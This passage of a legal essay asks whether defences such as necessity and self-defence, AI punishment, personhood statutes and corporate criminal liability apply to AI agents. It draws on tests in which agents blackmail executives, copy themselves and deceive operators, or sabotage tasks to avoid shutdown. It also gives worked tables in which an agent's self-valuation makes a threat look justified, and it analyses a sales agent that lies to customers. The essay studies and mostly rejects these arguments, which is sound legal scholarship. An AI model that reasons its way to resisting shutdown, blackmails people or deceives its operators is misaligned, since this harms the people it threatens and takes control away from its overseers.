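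The agent might instead claim that shutdown would defeat a valuable goal it had been given. LeVasseur similarly argued that federal law protected laboratory animals and that he was carrying out the government's policy. The court agreed that there was such a policy, but held that the theft was at least as great an evil. It also noted that he had researched the release for a year without reporting the laboratory to the federal government.

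The agent's version is also weak because the goal belongs to the company. If a company tells an agent to promote American industrial competitiveness and then decides to replace the agent, the company has changed its mind about how to pursue its own goal. The agent cannot spare the company a harm by overruling it, any more than a clerk could blackmail an employer for the employer's own good. An assigned goal is also not a legal duty. In *Perka v The Queen*, a Canadian case that Brooke discussed in his judgment, Justice Bertha Wilson would have limited necessity as a justification to people carrying out a duty recognised by law.

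The claim is stronger if shutdown would hurt someone outside the company, such as the patients of the free clinic in the *SurvAIval* tests. A court can recognise harm to patients, but it would ask why the agent had not warned the clinic instead.

An agent that quietly copies itself to another server raises a slightly different problem because it threatens nobody. The closest human comparison is perhaps a prisoner who escapes from danger. Hawaii allows such prisoners a defence if they faced death, serious injury or sexual attack, could not get help from the prison or the courts, used no violence against innocent people, and reported to the authorities once they were safe. The Gemini agent that preserved its memory files would fail the last condition because it then deceived its operator, regardless of how the court viewed deletion.

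### Weighing the harms with numbers

Suppose that the email agent also passes on customers' reports of gas leaks, and that it fears its replacement will miss one. To keep the example simple, assume that it has no other way to prevent this than to threaten the executive. All the numbers are invented:

- The harm of the threat is 40, and the harm of a missed leak is 100.
- The agent puts the chance of a missed leak at 60%. A careful engineer would put it at 5%.
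- The agent values its own continuation at 50. The court gives it no value.

The harm avoided is the value of the agent's continuation plus 100 times the chance of a missed leak. The threat is the lesser harm if this total is more than 40.

| | Agent's estimate (60%) | Careful estimate (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent's values** | 50 + 60 = 110: justified | 50 + 5 = 55: justified |
| **Court's values** | 0 + 60 = 60: justified | 0 + 5 = 5: not justified |

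If the agent may decide how much each harm matters, its defence succeeds even after its estimate of the danger is corrected, because it gives more weight to its own continuation than to the harm to the executive. An agent that valued itself highly enough could justify almost anything this way. The law prevents this by leaving that decision to the court.

The result in the bottom row depends on whether the defence covers an honest mistake. Under the Code it does, because the actor need only believe that the conduct is necessary. Even a negligent mistake would leave the defence to a blackmail charge available, because blackmail requires more than negligence. Hawaii's legislature added a reasonableness standard, and the official commentary concludes that a negligent mistake can defeat the defence even when the crime requires intent. Alaska considers the circumstances as the defendant reasonably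 perceived them. The same threat could therefore be justified under the Code but criminal in Hawaii or Alaska.

There is good reason to forgive some mistakes, because people in an emergency act on probabilities. As Hawaii's commentary observes, nobody can guarantee that a raised knife will come down. But an agent's estimates depend largely on how its developer trained it, and every copy of the model may make the same mistake. If developers could rely on their agents' honest errors as a defence, those whose models exaggerated danger most would get the most protection.

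### Breaking a rule to save a life

The defence is most convincing when the agent is not trying to save itself. Suppose a clinic uses an agent to book appointments and plans to switch it off at midnight. At five to twelve, a patient writes that she has taken an overdose. The agent calls an ambulance but does not know her address, and none of the clinic's staff answer. It opens a file the clinic has forbidden it to read, finds the address, and delays its shutdown by ten minutes to guide the ambulance crew. Afterwards it reports everything it did and lets itself be switched off.

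If opening the file would otherwise be a computer crime, this seems a clear case of necessity. The agent tried the lawful alternatives, what it did was likely to work, and a life matters more than the privacy of one file. The agent did not need to value its own continuation.

The agent cannot be charged, so in practice the defence matters to the people behind it. A prosecutor might try to hold the clinic responsible for the agent's conduct. Unlike duress, necessity could help the clinic, because if opening the file was right, the clinic has no wrong to answer for.

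The Code requires a belief that the conduct is necessary, which is hard to establish here because nobody at the clinic knew about the overdose and a sceptic would say that the agent had no beliefs. A court could attribute the agent's assessment to the clinic, or ask what a person with the same information would have believed. At the least, if the prosecution relies on the agent's reasoning to prove that the clinic accessed the file deliberately, the clinic should be able to rely on the same reasoning to show why.

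The clinic might still be at fault for leaving nobody on duty. If the patient died and prosecutors charged the clinic with an offence of recklessness, then under the Code, the clinic could not plead an emergency that it had recklessly helped to create.

### Rules that a designer chose in advance

The designer who trained the agent to put lives before access rules may have made the decision to open the file months earlier. Hörnle (2024), in *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, discusses this problem using the example of self-driving cars that cannot avoid hurting someone. A driver who injures others to save their own life or their family may have an excuse, because the law makes allowance for fear and personal attachment. A programmer who decides that the car should always protect its passengers isn't acting under that distress, so the excuse does not apply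 to them.

Whether the programmer could be *justified* is harder to decide. Under German law, a driver who swerves and kills one person to save two risks punishment, because the law strongly favours passivity over killing someone to save a greater number. Hörnle points out that this preference makes little sense for the programmer, who has no passive option and must choose between two programs. Santoni de Sio (2017), in *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity*, looks to English and American necessity law for principles that could guide such choices.

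The clinic's designer has an easier choice, since nobody has to die. But the designer is choosing a rule for every message the agent will receive, including jokes and misunderstandings. A court would have to weigh the lives the rule could save against the private files agents would open for no good reason.

The designer also acts long before any emergency. That would be a problem in Hawaii or Delaware, where the harm must be imminent. The Code does not require imminence, and Brooke held in the twins' case that the principle is "one of necessity, not emergency". But having more time also gives the designer more lawful alternatives. The designer could ask the clinic to authorise emergency access to addresses, so that the agent would not have to break any rule. The designer can therefore rarely claim that breaking the law was the only way to save the patient, even when that was true of the agent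 at five to twelve.

### Self-defence against a lawful shutdown

A defendant who pleads self-defence does not have to show that they chose the lesser of two evils. Hörnle notes that German law does not even require the force to be proportionate. Self-defence might therefore be a better plea than necessity for an agent whose resistance caused more harm than it prevented.

Open Casebook's *Model Penal Code section 3.04* sets out the American model rule that a person may use force against another when they believe it is immediately necessary to protect themselves from that person's unlawful force. Elsewhere the Code defines unlawful force as force used without consent that amounts to a crime or a civil wrong. Such force remains unlawful even if the person using it has certain personal defences, such as duress or a lack of intent.

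The email agent does not meet this test. A company commits no crime or civil wrong against its own software by switching it off. The agent is not a person, and threatening to reveal an affair is not force. A model that let an executive suffocate would also have to satisfy the stricter rules on deadly force, which the Code permits only against dangers such as death, serious injury or kidnapping.

*Self-Defense Without Imminence (2019)* argues that the law should stop requiring an attack to be imminent, because the requirement can forbid the only force that would save the victim. This change would remove one obstacle for an agent that learned in the morning that it would be deleted at five o'clock. The agent would still have no defence, because the attack must also be unlawful and the deletion would be lawful.

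An intruder who tried to delete the agent would be acting unlawfully, but the agent could usually lock the intruder out without using force on anyone, and nobody would need a defence for that. A court is more likely to hear a case in which a person used force against an agent. For example, if an agent cut off the air in a room, someone might smash its server to save the people inside. Self-defence might not apply, because the Code refers to force by another *person*, but Hörnle thinks that necessity could cover destroying a robot that posed a substantial danger.

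### If AI systems had protected interests

If a legislature made it a crime to delete certain AI systems without a hearing, a company that skipped the hearing would be acting unlawfully. If the legislature had also made those systems persons, section 3.04 might allow them to resist. The section would not help a system whose owner had followed the procedure. Legal protection without personhood would change less. In LeVasseur's case, federal law protected the dolphins' welfare, but they still did not count as "another".

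CAFE's *When AI Refuses to Die* argues that systems which resist shutdown probably cannot feel pain and are not moral agents, but that their behaviour still deserves serious ethical consideration. This does not establish a right to resist, which would require showing that deletion can harm some systems. If it can, the argument for self-defence is the same as it is for people, because help may come too late and a right gives little protection if a company can destroy its holder before anyone can complain. Proposals to grant AI systems rights as an incentive to cooperate rest on a different argument.

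Hörnle thinks it is premature to treat robots and humans as equivalent. She doubts that great cognitive ability alone will lead people to demand rights for robots while robots differ from us in their bodies, social competence and emotional expression. This is mainly a prediction about what people will accept, and it could be right even if some system did have interests that mattered.

Opponents have a more practical argument, based on Lord Coleridge's question about who is to judge. An agent with a right to resist would first decide for itself whether its shutdown was unlawful, and if it was wrong, people would often find out only after it had acted. In Google DeepMind's tests, small changes in wording greatly altered how often a model sabotaged its work, which suggests that its judgement about when to resist would be unreliable. The Code already denies self-defence to people who wrongly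 believe that the force they are resisting is unlawful because they misunderstand the criminal law.

The law also sometimes requires people to submit even to unlawful force. Under the Code, a person may not use force to resist an arrest by someone they know to be a police officer, even if the arrest is illegal, and must challenge it afterwards. A legislature could apply the same rule to shutdowns, provided the company kept the system's weights and memory so that a court could order a restart.

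The twins' case offers a better model for permanent deletion. Mary could not defend herself, but the judges heard her own lawyers before the surgeons operated. A legislature that wanted to protect an AI system could require a company to go to court before deleting it, with someone appointed to speak for the system. It could do this without giving the system any right to threaten the executive.

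## Could the AI agent itself be convicted and punished?

These defences would probably all fail for the email agent, but nobody can currently put it on trial because software is not a legal person. Legal scholars have argued since at least 2010 about whether legislatures should change this.

### Hallevy's three models

Hallevy's *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) sets out three models of liability for crimes involving AI. *Machina Sapiens Criminalis*, a Bar News article for Australian barristers, ranks it among the more influential works in the field.

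The perpetration-via-another model applies the rule of innocent agency. Under that rule, an adult who sends a five-year-old to deliver drugs is guilty of the delivery. The model treats someone who uses an AI agent to commit a crime the same way. The person must have intended the agent to commit the crime, or at least known that it would, and nobody in the running example did.

The natural-probable-consequence model covers people who did not plan the offence the agent committed. Hallevy applies it to a programmer or user who was merely careless, or who set the agent to commit a different crime. Suppose a company tells its agent to break into a rival's mailbox and copy price lists, and the agent blackmails the rival's chief executive with what it finds. If the blackmail was foreseeable, the people who planned the break-in would be liable for it too.

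Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, find the label "natural and probable consequences" odd when applied to a careless programmer. In American law, the rule of that name normally makes someone who intentionally helped with one crime, such as a theft, liable for another crime that the thief foreseeably commits. A careless programmer has not helped with any crime and can be guilty only of offences for which carelessness is enough, which do not include blackmail.

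Under the direct liability model, a court would convict the AI itself. Hallevy argues that once an AI system meets every element of an offence, "there is no reason to prevent imposition of criminal liability upon it", and notes that courts already convict companies, which are artificial too. But a company consists of people whose mental states courts can attribute to it, and an AI system may have no such people.

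### A case for punishing AI

Abbott and Sarch, who taught law at the University of Surrey, made a more careful case for direct liability than Hallevy had, and then rejected it. They focus on "hard AI crimes", in which a machine does something that would be criminal for a person but no identifiable person is culpable. In one of their examples, Harvard uses an AI system to buy class materials for new students. The system learns from online discussions of engineering projects, buys radioactive material on the dark web and has it sent to student housing, where it kills students. Nobody could reasonably have foreseen this, and the programmers and the university had taken reasonable care.

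On their account, the state must justify a punishment by showing that it would do some good, that it would not break a principle such as the rule against punishing people more than they deserve, and that nothing else would work better.

Abbott and Sarch accept that convicting one AI system would probably not deter others, because the systems of 2019 did not respond to criminal sanctions. It might still deter developers and owners, who would take more care in building and running a valuable system if they stood to lose it. Victims might also feel vindicated by an official condemnation, although Abbott and Sarch warn that a public wish for revenge does not make revenge just.

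The main objection in principle is that an AI system has no mind, so it cannot have a guilty one. A court could get around this by attributing the developer's or user's mental state to the system, but not in hard AI crimes, where no human has a guilty mind. A legislature could instead create strict liability offences that only AI systems can commit. Lawyers usually object that strict liability punishes the innocent, but Abbott and Sarch think an AI system has no obvious claim to protection from such punishment, because it has no interests. The legislature would also have to deal with the requirement of a voluntary act, which it could do by giving AI systems a legal duty to avoid certain harms and making it an offence for them to breach that duty.

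Their most ambitious answer is that an AI system could itself be culpable. On the theory they adopt, people are criminally culpable when their actions show too little regard for interests that the law protects, whatever they privately felt. For example, a company shows too little regard if it carries on as before after its staff learn that its waste is seeping into a town's drinking water. An AI system that can take account of people's interests and of legal rules might also show too little regard. To decide whether such a system acted with purpose, a court would ask whether it looked for ways to make the outcome more likely and adjusted its behaviour accordingly. The email agent might well meet this test, and it might also meet the other functional tests of intention.

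A sceptic could say that a thorough search will always find a human at fault. Abbott and Sarch reply that the state would then have to criminalise momentary lapses of attention and investigate organisations to find them. They accept that destroying an AI system could hurt an innocent owner, but point out that imprisoning a parent also hurts the children.

It is also unclear whether anything a court did to an AI system would count as punishment. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defined punishment as involving pain or other consequences "normally considered unpleasant". Abbott and Sarch stress the word "normally", since prison was still a punishment for the Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik, who wanted to go there to further his political aims. They suggest that deletion might be bad for an AI system in the limited sense that drought is bad for a plant. If that isn't enough for punishment,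 a court could still convict the system without claiming to punish it.

These answers are in tension. Strict liability is fair to an AI system only if nothing a court does can wrong it, and Abbott and Sarch concede that this would change if such systems could feel pleasure and pain. But the less a sentence matters to the defendant, the less it resembles a punishment. If a legislature came to believe that AI systems could suffer, it would have more reason to call deletion a punishment, but also more reason to require proof of fault before imposing it.

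### Why Abbott and Sarch reject it anyway

Abbott and Sarch reject AI punishment because they think the alternatives have fewer drawbacks. An AI system would need legal personality before anyone could charge it. They agree that this could consist only of duties, but they worry that rights would follow. In 1933 Justice Louis Brandeis warned that companies with too many rights could come to dominate the state. The Supreme Court has since recognised companies' right to spend money on political speech, and has let a for-profit company claim religious beliefs. Criminal trials might also lead people to think AI systems are more like humans than they are, and to expect too much of them.

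One proposal is to hold a person or company responsible instead of the AI. Each AI system would have a "Responsible Person". For a commercial product, this would by default be the manufacturer or supplier, and otherwise it would be the owner, developer or user. The law would require this person to supervise the system and would make it an offence to neglect that duty. A conviction would express much of the same condemnation as convicting the AI, without relying on a legal fiction about the machine's mind.

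This seems right, partly because nearly all the deterrence they expect from punishing AI comes from its effect on people. Fining a developer is a more direct way to make it more careful than deleting its product. One of their premises is out of date, though. The models in Anthropic's 2025 tests responded to the prospect of replacement, so it no longer seems far-fetched that an AI system might respond to a sanction.

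### From blame to deterrence

Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *'Hard AI crime'*, want to use that possibility without blaming the machine. Their example is a trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts to prevent it. They think such an agent may act intentionally and still lack what criminal responsibility requires. This leaves a responsibility gap, in which the harm would be a crime if a person had caused it, but no person is culpable.

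Nerantzi and Sartor would respond to hard AI crimes with a system of deterrence separate from criminal law. They base it on the economic theory of crime, which treats offenders as people who weigh the likely penalty against the likely gain. Economists call an imaginary person who always reasons this way *homo economicus*. Few real offenders always reason this way, but Nerantzi and Sartor argue that a machine might, and they call such a machine *machina economica*.

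The Max Planck Institute's *AI Crime*, a German research project, proposes a legal category for AI agents between persons and things. It argues that the debate will not progress as long as the law recognises only those two. Like children, agents could commit a criminal act intentionally without being culpable, so no court could punish them. But a mechanism for obeying the law, such as an "AI deterrence formula", could be built into their decision-making in advance, which is not possible with children. The state would punish only people who left this mechanism out, or who carelessly handed their work to an agent. The researchers expect to publish a book in 2027 or 2028. A related doctoral project at the institute, *Three Criminal Responsibility Paradigms for Artificial Intelligence Agency*, also considers whether agents could be morally educated to do less harm.

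This category would let a court find that the email agent meant to coerce the executive and still refuse to put the agent on trial. The comparison with children is less convincing, because the law excuses young children largely on the ground that they do not properly understand that their actions are wrong, and GPT-4.5 considered the risk of behaving unethically before it wrote its threat. If the agent isn't culpable, there must be another reason, perhaps that it cannot feel blame.

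### Deterring an agent that already faces deletion

In the economic theory of crime, a penalty deters an offender if the probability of the sanction, multiplied by its cost to the offender, exceeds the gain from the offence:

*p* × *S* > *G*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trading agent expects to gain 50 from manipulating a market and values its continued operation at 100. If it has a 90% chance of being caught and the penalty is deletion, the expected penalty is 0.9 × 100 = 90. This is more than 50, so a calculating agent would obey the law.

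If the email agent has the same values, staying in operation is worth 100 to it. There is a 50% chance that the executive will give in, so the threat seems to be worth 50. There is again a 90% chance that someone will discover the blackmail and delete the agent. The formula again gives 90 against 50, but it wrongly counts deletion as a loss of 100 even though the agent is due to be shut down at five o'clock anyway.

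If the agent stays silent, the company deletes it and it has nothing. If it sends the threat, it survives only if the executive gives in and nobody finds out. The chance of this is 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%, which is worth 5. The threat is therefore the better choice whenever the chance of detection is below 100%. Deletion after a trial can take away what the agent gained by blackmail, but it can't leave the agent worse off than if it had obeyed. The company could take away the same gain without a trial by going ahead with the replacement. The agent would also lose no more by letting the executive suffocate than by blackmailing him.

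To deter this agent, the law would have to threaten something that it would keep if it behaved. Suppose the developer stores a copy of every agent it retires, so that someone could restart it one day, but destroys the copies of agents that commit crimes. If the email agent values its stored copy at 40, the results change:

| Agent and penalty | Chance of being caught | Value of obeying | Value of offending | Deterred? |
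|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading agent; deletion | 90% | 100 | 100 + 50 − 90 = 60 | Yes |
| Email agent; deletion | 90% | 0 | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | **No** |
| Email agent; deletion and loss of the stored copy | 90% | 40 | 0.1 × (40 + 50) = 9 | Yes |
| Email agent; deletion and loss of the stored copy | 30% | 40 | 0.7 × (40 + 50) = 63 | **No** |

All this assumes that the agent has stable preferences and acts on them, which is doubtful for a model as sensitive to wording as Gemini was in Google DeepMind's tests. It also assumes that the agent cares about what the law threatens. An agent that cared only about the free clinic's notes from the *SurvAIval* tests would care little about a stored copy, and a court could hardly punish it by destroying the notes.

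A mechanism built into the agent in advance would work whether or not anyone caught the agent. If the developer built in a penalty of 60 for sending a threat, the agent would not blackmail the executive for an expected gain of 50, even if it was sure to get away with it, but it would for a gain of 70. Criminal law forbids blackmail however much the blackmailer would gain, so a developer that can build in a penalty should try to build in a prohibition. Abbott and Sarch likewise think it may be more effective to program an AI system to obey the law from the start than to program it to respond to convictions.

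### Giving AI systems something to lose

An agent might be afraid to lose property as well as a stored copy. Salib has suggested that the law could give AI systems incentives directly, through legal duties or powers, as it does for companies. He and the philosopher Simon Goldstein develop the idea in *AI Rights for Human Safety*.

Salib and Goldstein are concerned with future AI systems that are about as capable as people and have goals that people do not share. They describe the relationship between people and these systems as a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would do better in peace than in conflict, but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. An AI system gains little by holding back, because people may switch it off at any time, and it owns nothing and cannot enforce a promise.

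Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. Humans and AI systems could then trade repeatedly, in small amounts, and an AI system that attacked people would lose everything it expected to earn from future trade. They think that a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection the law gives some animals, would have little effect because it would not make cooperation more profitable.

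If the agent in the email case could own property, a court could fine it. The agent could perhaps also have used its money to rent a server to run on, and never threatened anyone. But the prospect of a fine would deter the agent only if it could otherwise spend the money on staying in operation past five o'clock, when it was due to be shut down, or on some goal that would outlast it. There is little evidence that current models value money in this way.

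The proposal is also dangerous because an AI system that can own property and make contracts can buy computing power and hire people. The rights that give it a reason to cooperate also make it more capable of doing harm if it doesn't. Abbott and Sarch's worry about the growth of rights applies even more strongly here, since Salib and Goldstein would start by granting rights and not only duties. Their argument depends on trade being worth more to a powerful system than what it could take by force.

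### Which copy would be the offender?

The defendant must still be the same defendant when the court passes sentence. This is rarely in doubt with human beings, but in the email agent's case the defendant could be either the single instance or the whole model.

If a court convicted only the instance that wrote the threat, it could order the company to erase that instance's memory and instructions. The company could then start another agent from the same weights, and that agent might well make the same threat in the same situation, because the erasure would not have changed the weights.

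Convicting the model and ordering the developer to withdraw the weights would address that cause, but it would also shut down every other copy. The objection in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* about "innocent" instances holds only if an instance can be innocent. If it can, punishing one instance for another's email is like jailing a blackmailer's identical twin because the twin would probably have done the same. If it can't, the model is a faulty product and can be recalled without a conviction, just as carmakers recall every car with the same defective brakes. In either case, customers who did nothing wrong would lose a service they rely on.

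Retraining looks like a more sensible sentence, and the drop in blackmail that Kutasov and colleagues achieved suggests that it can work. But Hart's definition also requires that punishment fall on an offender for an offence. If retraining changes the weights enough to remove the tendency to blackmail, it is debatable whether the resulting model is still the offender. It may keep no trace of the crime, whereas a reformed prisoner usually remembers the crime and has to live with having committed it.

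The developer could also start retraining the model as soon as it read the logs, without waiting for a verdict. By the time of the trial, it might already have retired and deleted the model for commercial reasons, so a sentence of deletion would have no further effect.

Copies also make deterrence harder. An agent that cared about the survival of its weights rather than its own instance would lose nothing if a company deleted one instance. If it had already copied itself to a server nobody could find, a court could convict it but not carry out the sentence. Abbott and Sarch expect a similar problem with AI systems that run on a blockchain, a record spread over many computers, because nobody may be able to switch them off.

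### State laws that deny AI personhood

Several American states have already ruled out AI defendants, although no one has yet tried to charge one. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine state legislatures that had introduced or passed laws denying AI systems legal personhood, consciousness or moral status. Laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah stop government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Tennessee has since joined them, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). Oklahoma's bill passed the House but stalled in the Senate, and its sponsor may revive some of his ideas, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).

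| State | What the measure does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Bars recognition of AI as a legal person | Enacted 2022 |
| North Dakota | Bars recognition of AI as a legal person | Enacted 2023 |
| Utah | Bars recognition of AI as a legal person | Enacted 2024; a court challenge was pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from the word "person" in the state code | Enacted April 2026 |
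| Oklahoma | Would declare that AI systems are not persons | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026; stalled in the Senate |
| Ohio | Would declare AI systems nonsentient and unable to bear liability | In a House committee, with its last listed hearing in November 2025 |
| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington | Would deny legal personhood to AI and other nonhuman things | Pending in June 2026 |

Not all of these measures began as responses to AI. The sponsor of Washington's bill introduced it after voters in the city of Everett gave legal rights to a river. The bill's list of things that cannot be legal persons also includes the weather and astronomical objects. Missouri and South Carolina use the same list.

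The effect on the email agent is clearest in Tennessee, where a criminal statute that applies to "a person" now excludes software. State laws do not bind Congress, which could still make AI systems liable under federal law.

The Regulatory Review criticises the laws for having no expiry date and no procedure for considering new scientific evidence. It cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. It suggests that such laws should lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific report should trigger a review. The criticism applies better to Ohio's bill, which would make a declaration about the nature of AI, than to Tennessee's law, which changed only a definition. A legislature can deny AI systems personhood for practical reasons without deciding whether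 they feel anything, just as it grants personhood to companies, which feel nothing. Legislators can also repeal any of these laws.

Ohio's bill is the most explicit about who should be held responsible instead. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wants to stop people from using "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a defence, according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would void any attempt to hold an AI system liable and make the owner or user who "directed or employed" the system responsible for harm. The bill defines an owner as anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates the system, which could include both the developer and the deployer of the email agent. Having called the agent "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not help them. The bill would also prevent AI systems from owning property,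 so Salib and Goldstein's proposal could not operate in Ohio.

An Ohio prosecutor would still have to find a person or company with the mental state that blackmail requires, because the bill does not make an owner guilty whenever its AI system sends a threat.

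## Can a company be guilty of what its AI agent did?

A prosecutor who can't charge the email agent could charge the company that deployed it. The words "person" and "whoever" in US federal statutes include companies. But a company has no mind, so a court can convict it of an offence such as blackmail only by treating somebody else's mental state as the company's. Legal systems differ over whose mental state counts, but they all assume it is a human's.

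### Employees whose guilt becomes the company's

Under US federal law, a company can be guilty of crimes that require a guilty mind, though judges once thought this impossible. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court held that a court could fine a railroad for illegal rebates its managers had given on sugar shipments, because of "the knowledge and intent of its agents". Federal courts now apply this doctrine, *respondeat superior*, to crimes in general. They attribute an employee's acts and state of mind to the company if the employee was acting within the scope of the job and meant, at least partly, to benefit the company.

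*Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) cites cases in which courts read both conditions generously. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a hotel's purchasing agent threatened to stop buying from a supplier unless it contributed to a local association. His managers had told him not to do this, and he said he had acted out of personal pique, but the court still held the company liable. In *United States v. Automated Medical Laboratories* (1985), it was enough that an ambitious employee had acted partly for the company's benefit. In *United States v. Sun-Diamond Growers* (1998), an executive's scheme deceived his own company and cost it money, but the company was still liable because he had also hoped to win it favour with the agriculture secretary.

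An AI agent cannot supply the guilty mind under this rule as it stands. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) points out that the rule presupposes a culpable human whose intent a court can attribute to the company. Calling the software an "agent" does not change this, because an agent in law is a person who has agreed to act for someone else and under their control, and software is not a person who can agree.

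A second American doctrine, collective knowledge, does not require any single employee to be guilty. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals. The appeals court let the jury add together what different employees knew. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and a colleague knew another, the bank was treated as knowing both. Other courts have been slow to adopt the doctrine.

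Adding up what employees know could matter in the email case even if the agent knows nothing. Suppose an engineer has read that such agents make threats when they face replacement, an IT manager knows that the replacement is due at five o'clock, and an assistant knows that the executive's private messages pass through the mailbox. None of them sees the danger, but the company would know all three facts. That could help prove an offence for which awareness of a risk is enough. It would not prove blackmail, because combining their knowledge can't produce an aim that none of them had.

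The law is unsettled on whether a company knows information that only its software has read. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes formal measures of what a company knows when it uses AI to store and retrieve information, in a form that courts could examine.

The Model Penal Code makes it harder than federal law does to convict a company of a serious crime. Under section 2.07, a court can convict a company of most of the Code's own offences only if the board or a "high managerial agent" authorised, requested, commanded, performed or recklessly tolerated the offence. A high managerial agent is someone senior enough for their conduct to represent the company's policy. Because reckless tolerance is enough, a company could be guilty of an offence that requires purpose, such as criminal coercion, through a manager who was only reckless. But somebody must have committed the offence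 that the manager tolerated, and software currently can't commit offences.

### Senior managers and company culture

Under the traditional test in English law, described in HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences*, a company was guilty only if someone senior enough to represent its "directing mind and will" had committed the offence. The leading case is *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass* (1971). A Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a discount, ran out of the discounted packs, and charged a customer the full price because the store manager had not checked the shelves. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and the fault lay with "another person". The House of Lords held that the store manager was "another person" because he was too junior to count as Tesco itself.

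Parliament has since relaxed the test twice. From December 2023, a company was also guilty of an economic crime if a senior manager committed it. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* replaced that provision on 29 June 2026 and applies to every offence, including blackmail. The senior manager must have acted within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Hargreaves (2026) warns in *Section 250* that a company cannot defend itself by showing it had reasonable procedures. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) reports that prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 version by July 2026. Nobody therefore knows how far down a company's hierarchy the term "senior manager" extends.

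The senior manager rule almost certainly does not extend to software. The Act defines a senior manager as "an individual" with a significant role in managing or organising the company's activities, or a substantial part of them. In English statutes, "individual" ordinarily means a human being. An AI agent would therefore not qualify even if it ran an entire division.

Australia's federal criminal code depends less on any one person's state of mind. A company has the intention, knowledge or recklessness that an offence requires if it permitted the offence "expressly, tacitly or impliedly", in the words of JD Supra's *When Insider Risk Becomes Corporate Risk*. A prosecutor can prove this by showing that the company's culture, meaning its attitudes, policies and practices, encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law.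 The way a company treated warnings about its agents could therefore be evidence of fault. The code still requires an employee, agent or officer to have carried out the forbidden conduct, so a court would first have to decide whether software can be any of these.

### Failing to prevent a fraud

The UK also punishes companies for failing to prevent certain crimes. Parliament first did this for bribery in 2010, and the most important recent example is section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*. A large organisation is guilty if a person associated with it commits a listed fraud offence, intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. An organisation is large if it meets at least two of three thresholds: turnover above £36 million, a balance sheet above £18 million, or more than 250 employees. The offence came into force on 1 September 2025, according to the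 Law Society's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act*. Prosecutors do not have to show that managers ordered the fraud or knew about it, but the company has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

A company can be guilty of failing to prevent fraud even if nobody in management had a guilty mind, but the associated person who committed the fraud must have had one. WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) stresses that the prosecution must prove the underlying fraud to the criminal standard. An AI agent may perform services for a company, but it is not a "person". The firm that supplies the agent is a person and might count as an associated person, but it would have to commit the fraud itself, so the prosecutor would need a guilty human inside the supplier.

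This offence could not cover the email agent's threat in any case, because blackmail is not on the list. Ministers can add only offences of dishonesty, money laundering offences, or offences similar to those already listed. The English definition of blackmail does not mention dishonesty.

### An agent that turns on its own company

Even if a court treated the email agent as an employee that could commit crimes, *respondeat superior* would be a poor fit. Sending email was the agent's job, and *Hilton* suggests that a court might overlook that nobody wanted it to make threats. It would be harder to show that the agent intended to benefit the company. The company had decided it would be better off with a new system, and the agent threatened one of its executives to get that decision reversed. A clerk who did this to keep a job would be acting against the employer. In *Standard Oil Co. of Texas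 v. United States* (1962), a federal appeals court overturned a company's convictions because its employees had committed the offences for an outsider's benefit.

The result may depend on why the agent resisted. If the company had given the agent a goal, as in some of Anthropic's tests, a prosecutor could argue that the agent meant to benefit the company, even if it badly misjudged the company's interests. Courts consider whether the employee intended to benefit the company, not whether the company actually gained, and *Automated Medical Laboratories* allows mixed motives. The argument is much weaker if the agent had no assigned goal, or knew that its replacement would pursue the same one. The benefit requirement is most clearly unmet when an agent acts only to keep itself running.

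In England, a company can be guilty under section 250 even if it gains nothing from the offence. Osborne Clarke gives the example of a senior manager who diverts company money into a private account, which could make the company guilty of a fraud against itself. By the same reasoning, if the head of operations told the email agent to threaten the executive, the company could be guilty of blackmailing one of its own staff. In the running example nobody gave that instruction, so no senior manager has committed an offence that could be attributed to the company.

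### An agent that lies to meet a sales target

Suppose the same company, a large one, gives another agent a target of 500 new subscriptions a month. The agent starts falsely telling customers that the product has a safety certificate. The lie falls within the agent's job and brings in money for the company. The table compares the two cases on the assumption that a court would treat each agent as an employee that can commit crimes.

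| Route to convicting the company | Email agent threatens the executive | Sales agent lies to customers |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law: *respondeat superior* | Fails if the agent acted only to keep itself running | **Succeeds** |
| Model Penal Code, section 2.07 | Fails unless a senior manager authorised or recklessly tolerated the threat | Fails unless a senior manager authorised or recklessly tolerated the lie |
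| UK: section 250 | Fails, because the agent is not a senior manager | Fails for the same reason |
| Australia: corporate culture | Fails unless the company's culture tolerated threats | Succeeds if the company wanted sales at any cost |
| UK: failure to prevent fraud | Fails, because blackmail is not a listed offence | **Succeeds** unless the company had reasonable procedures |

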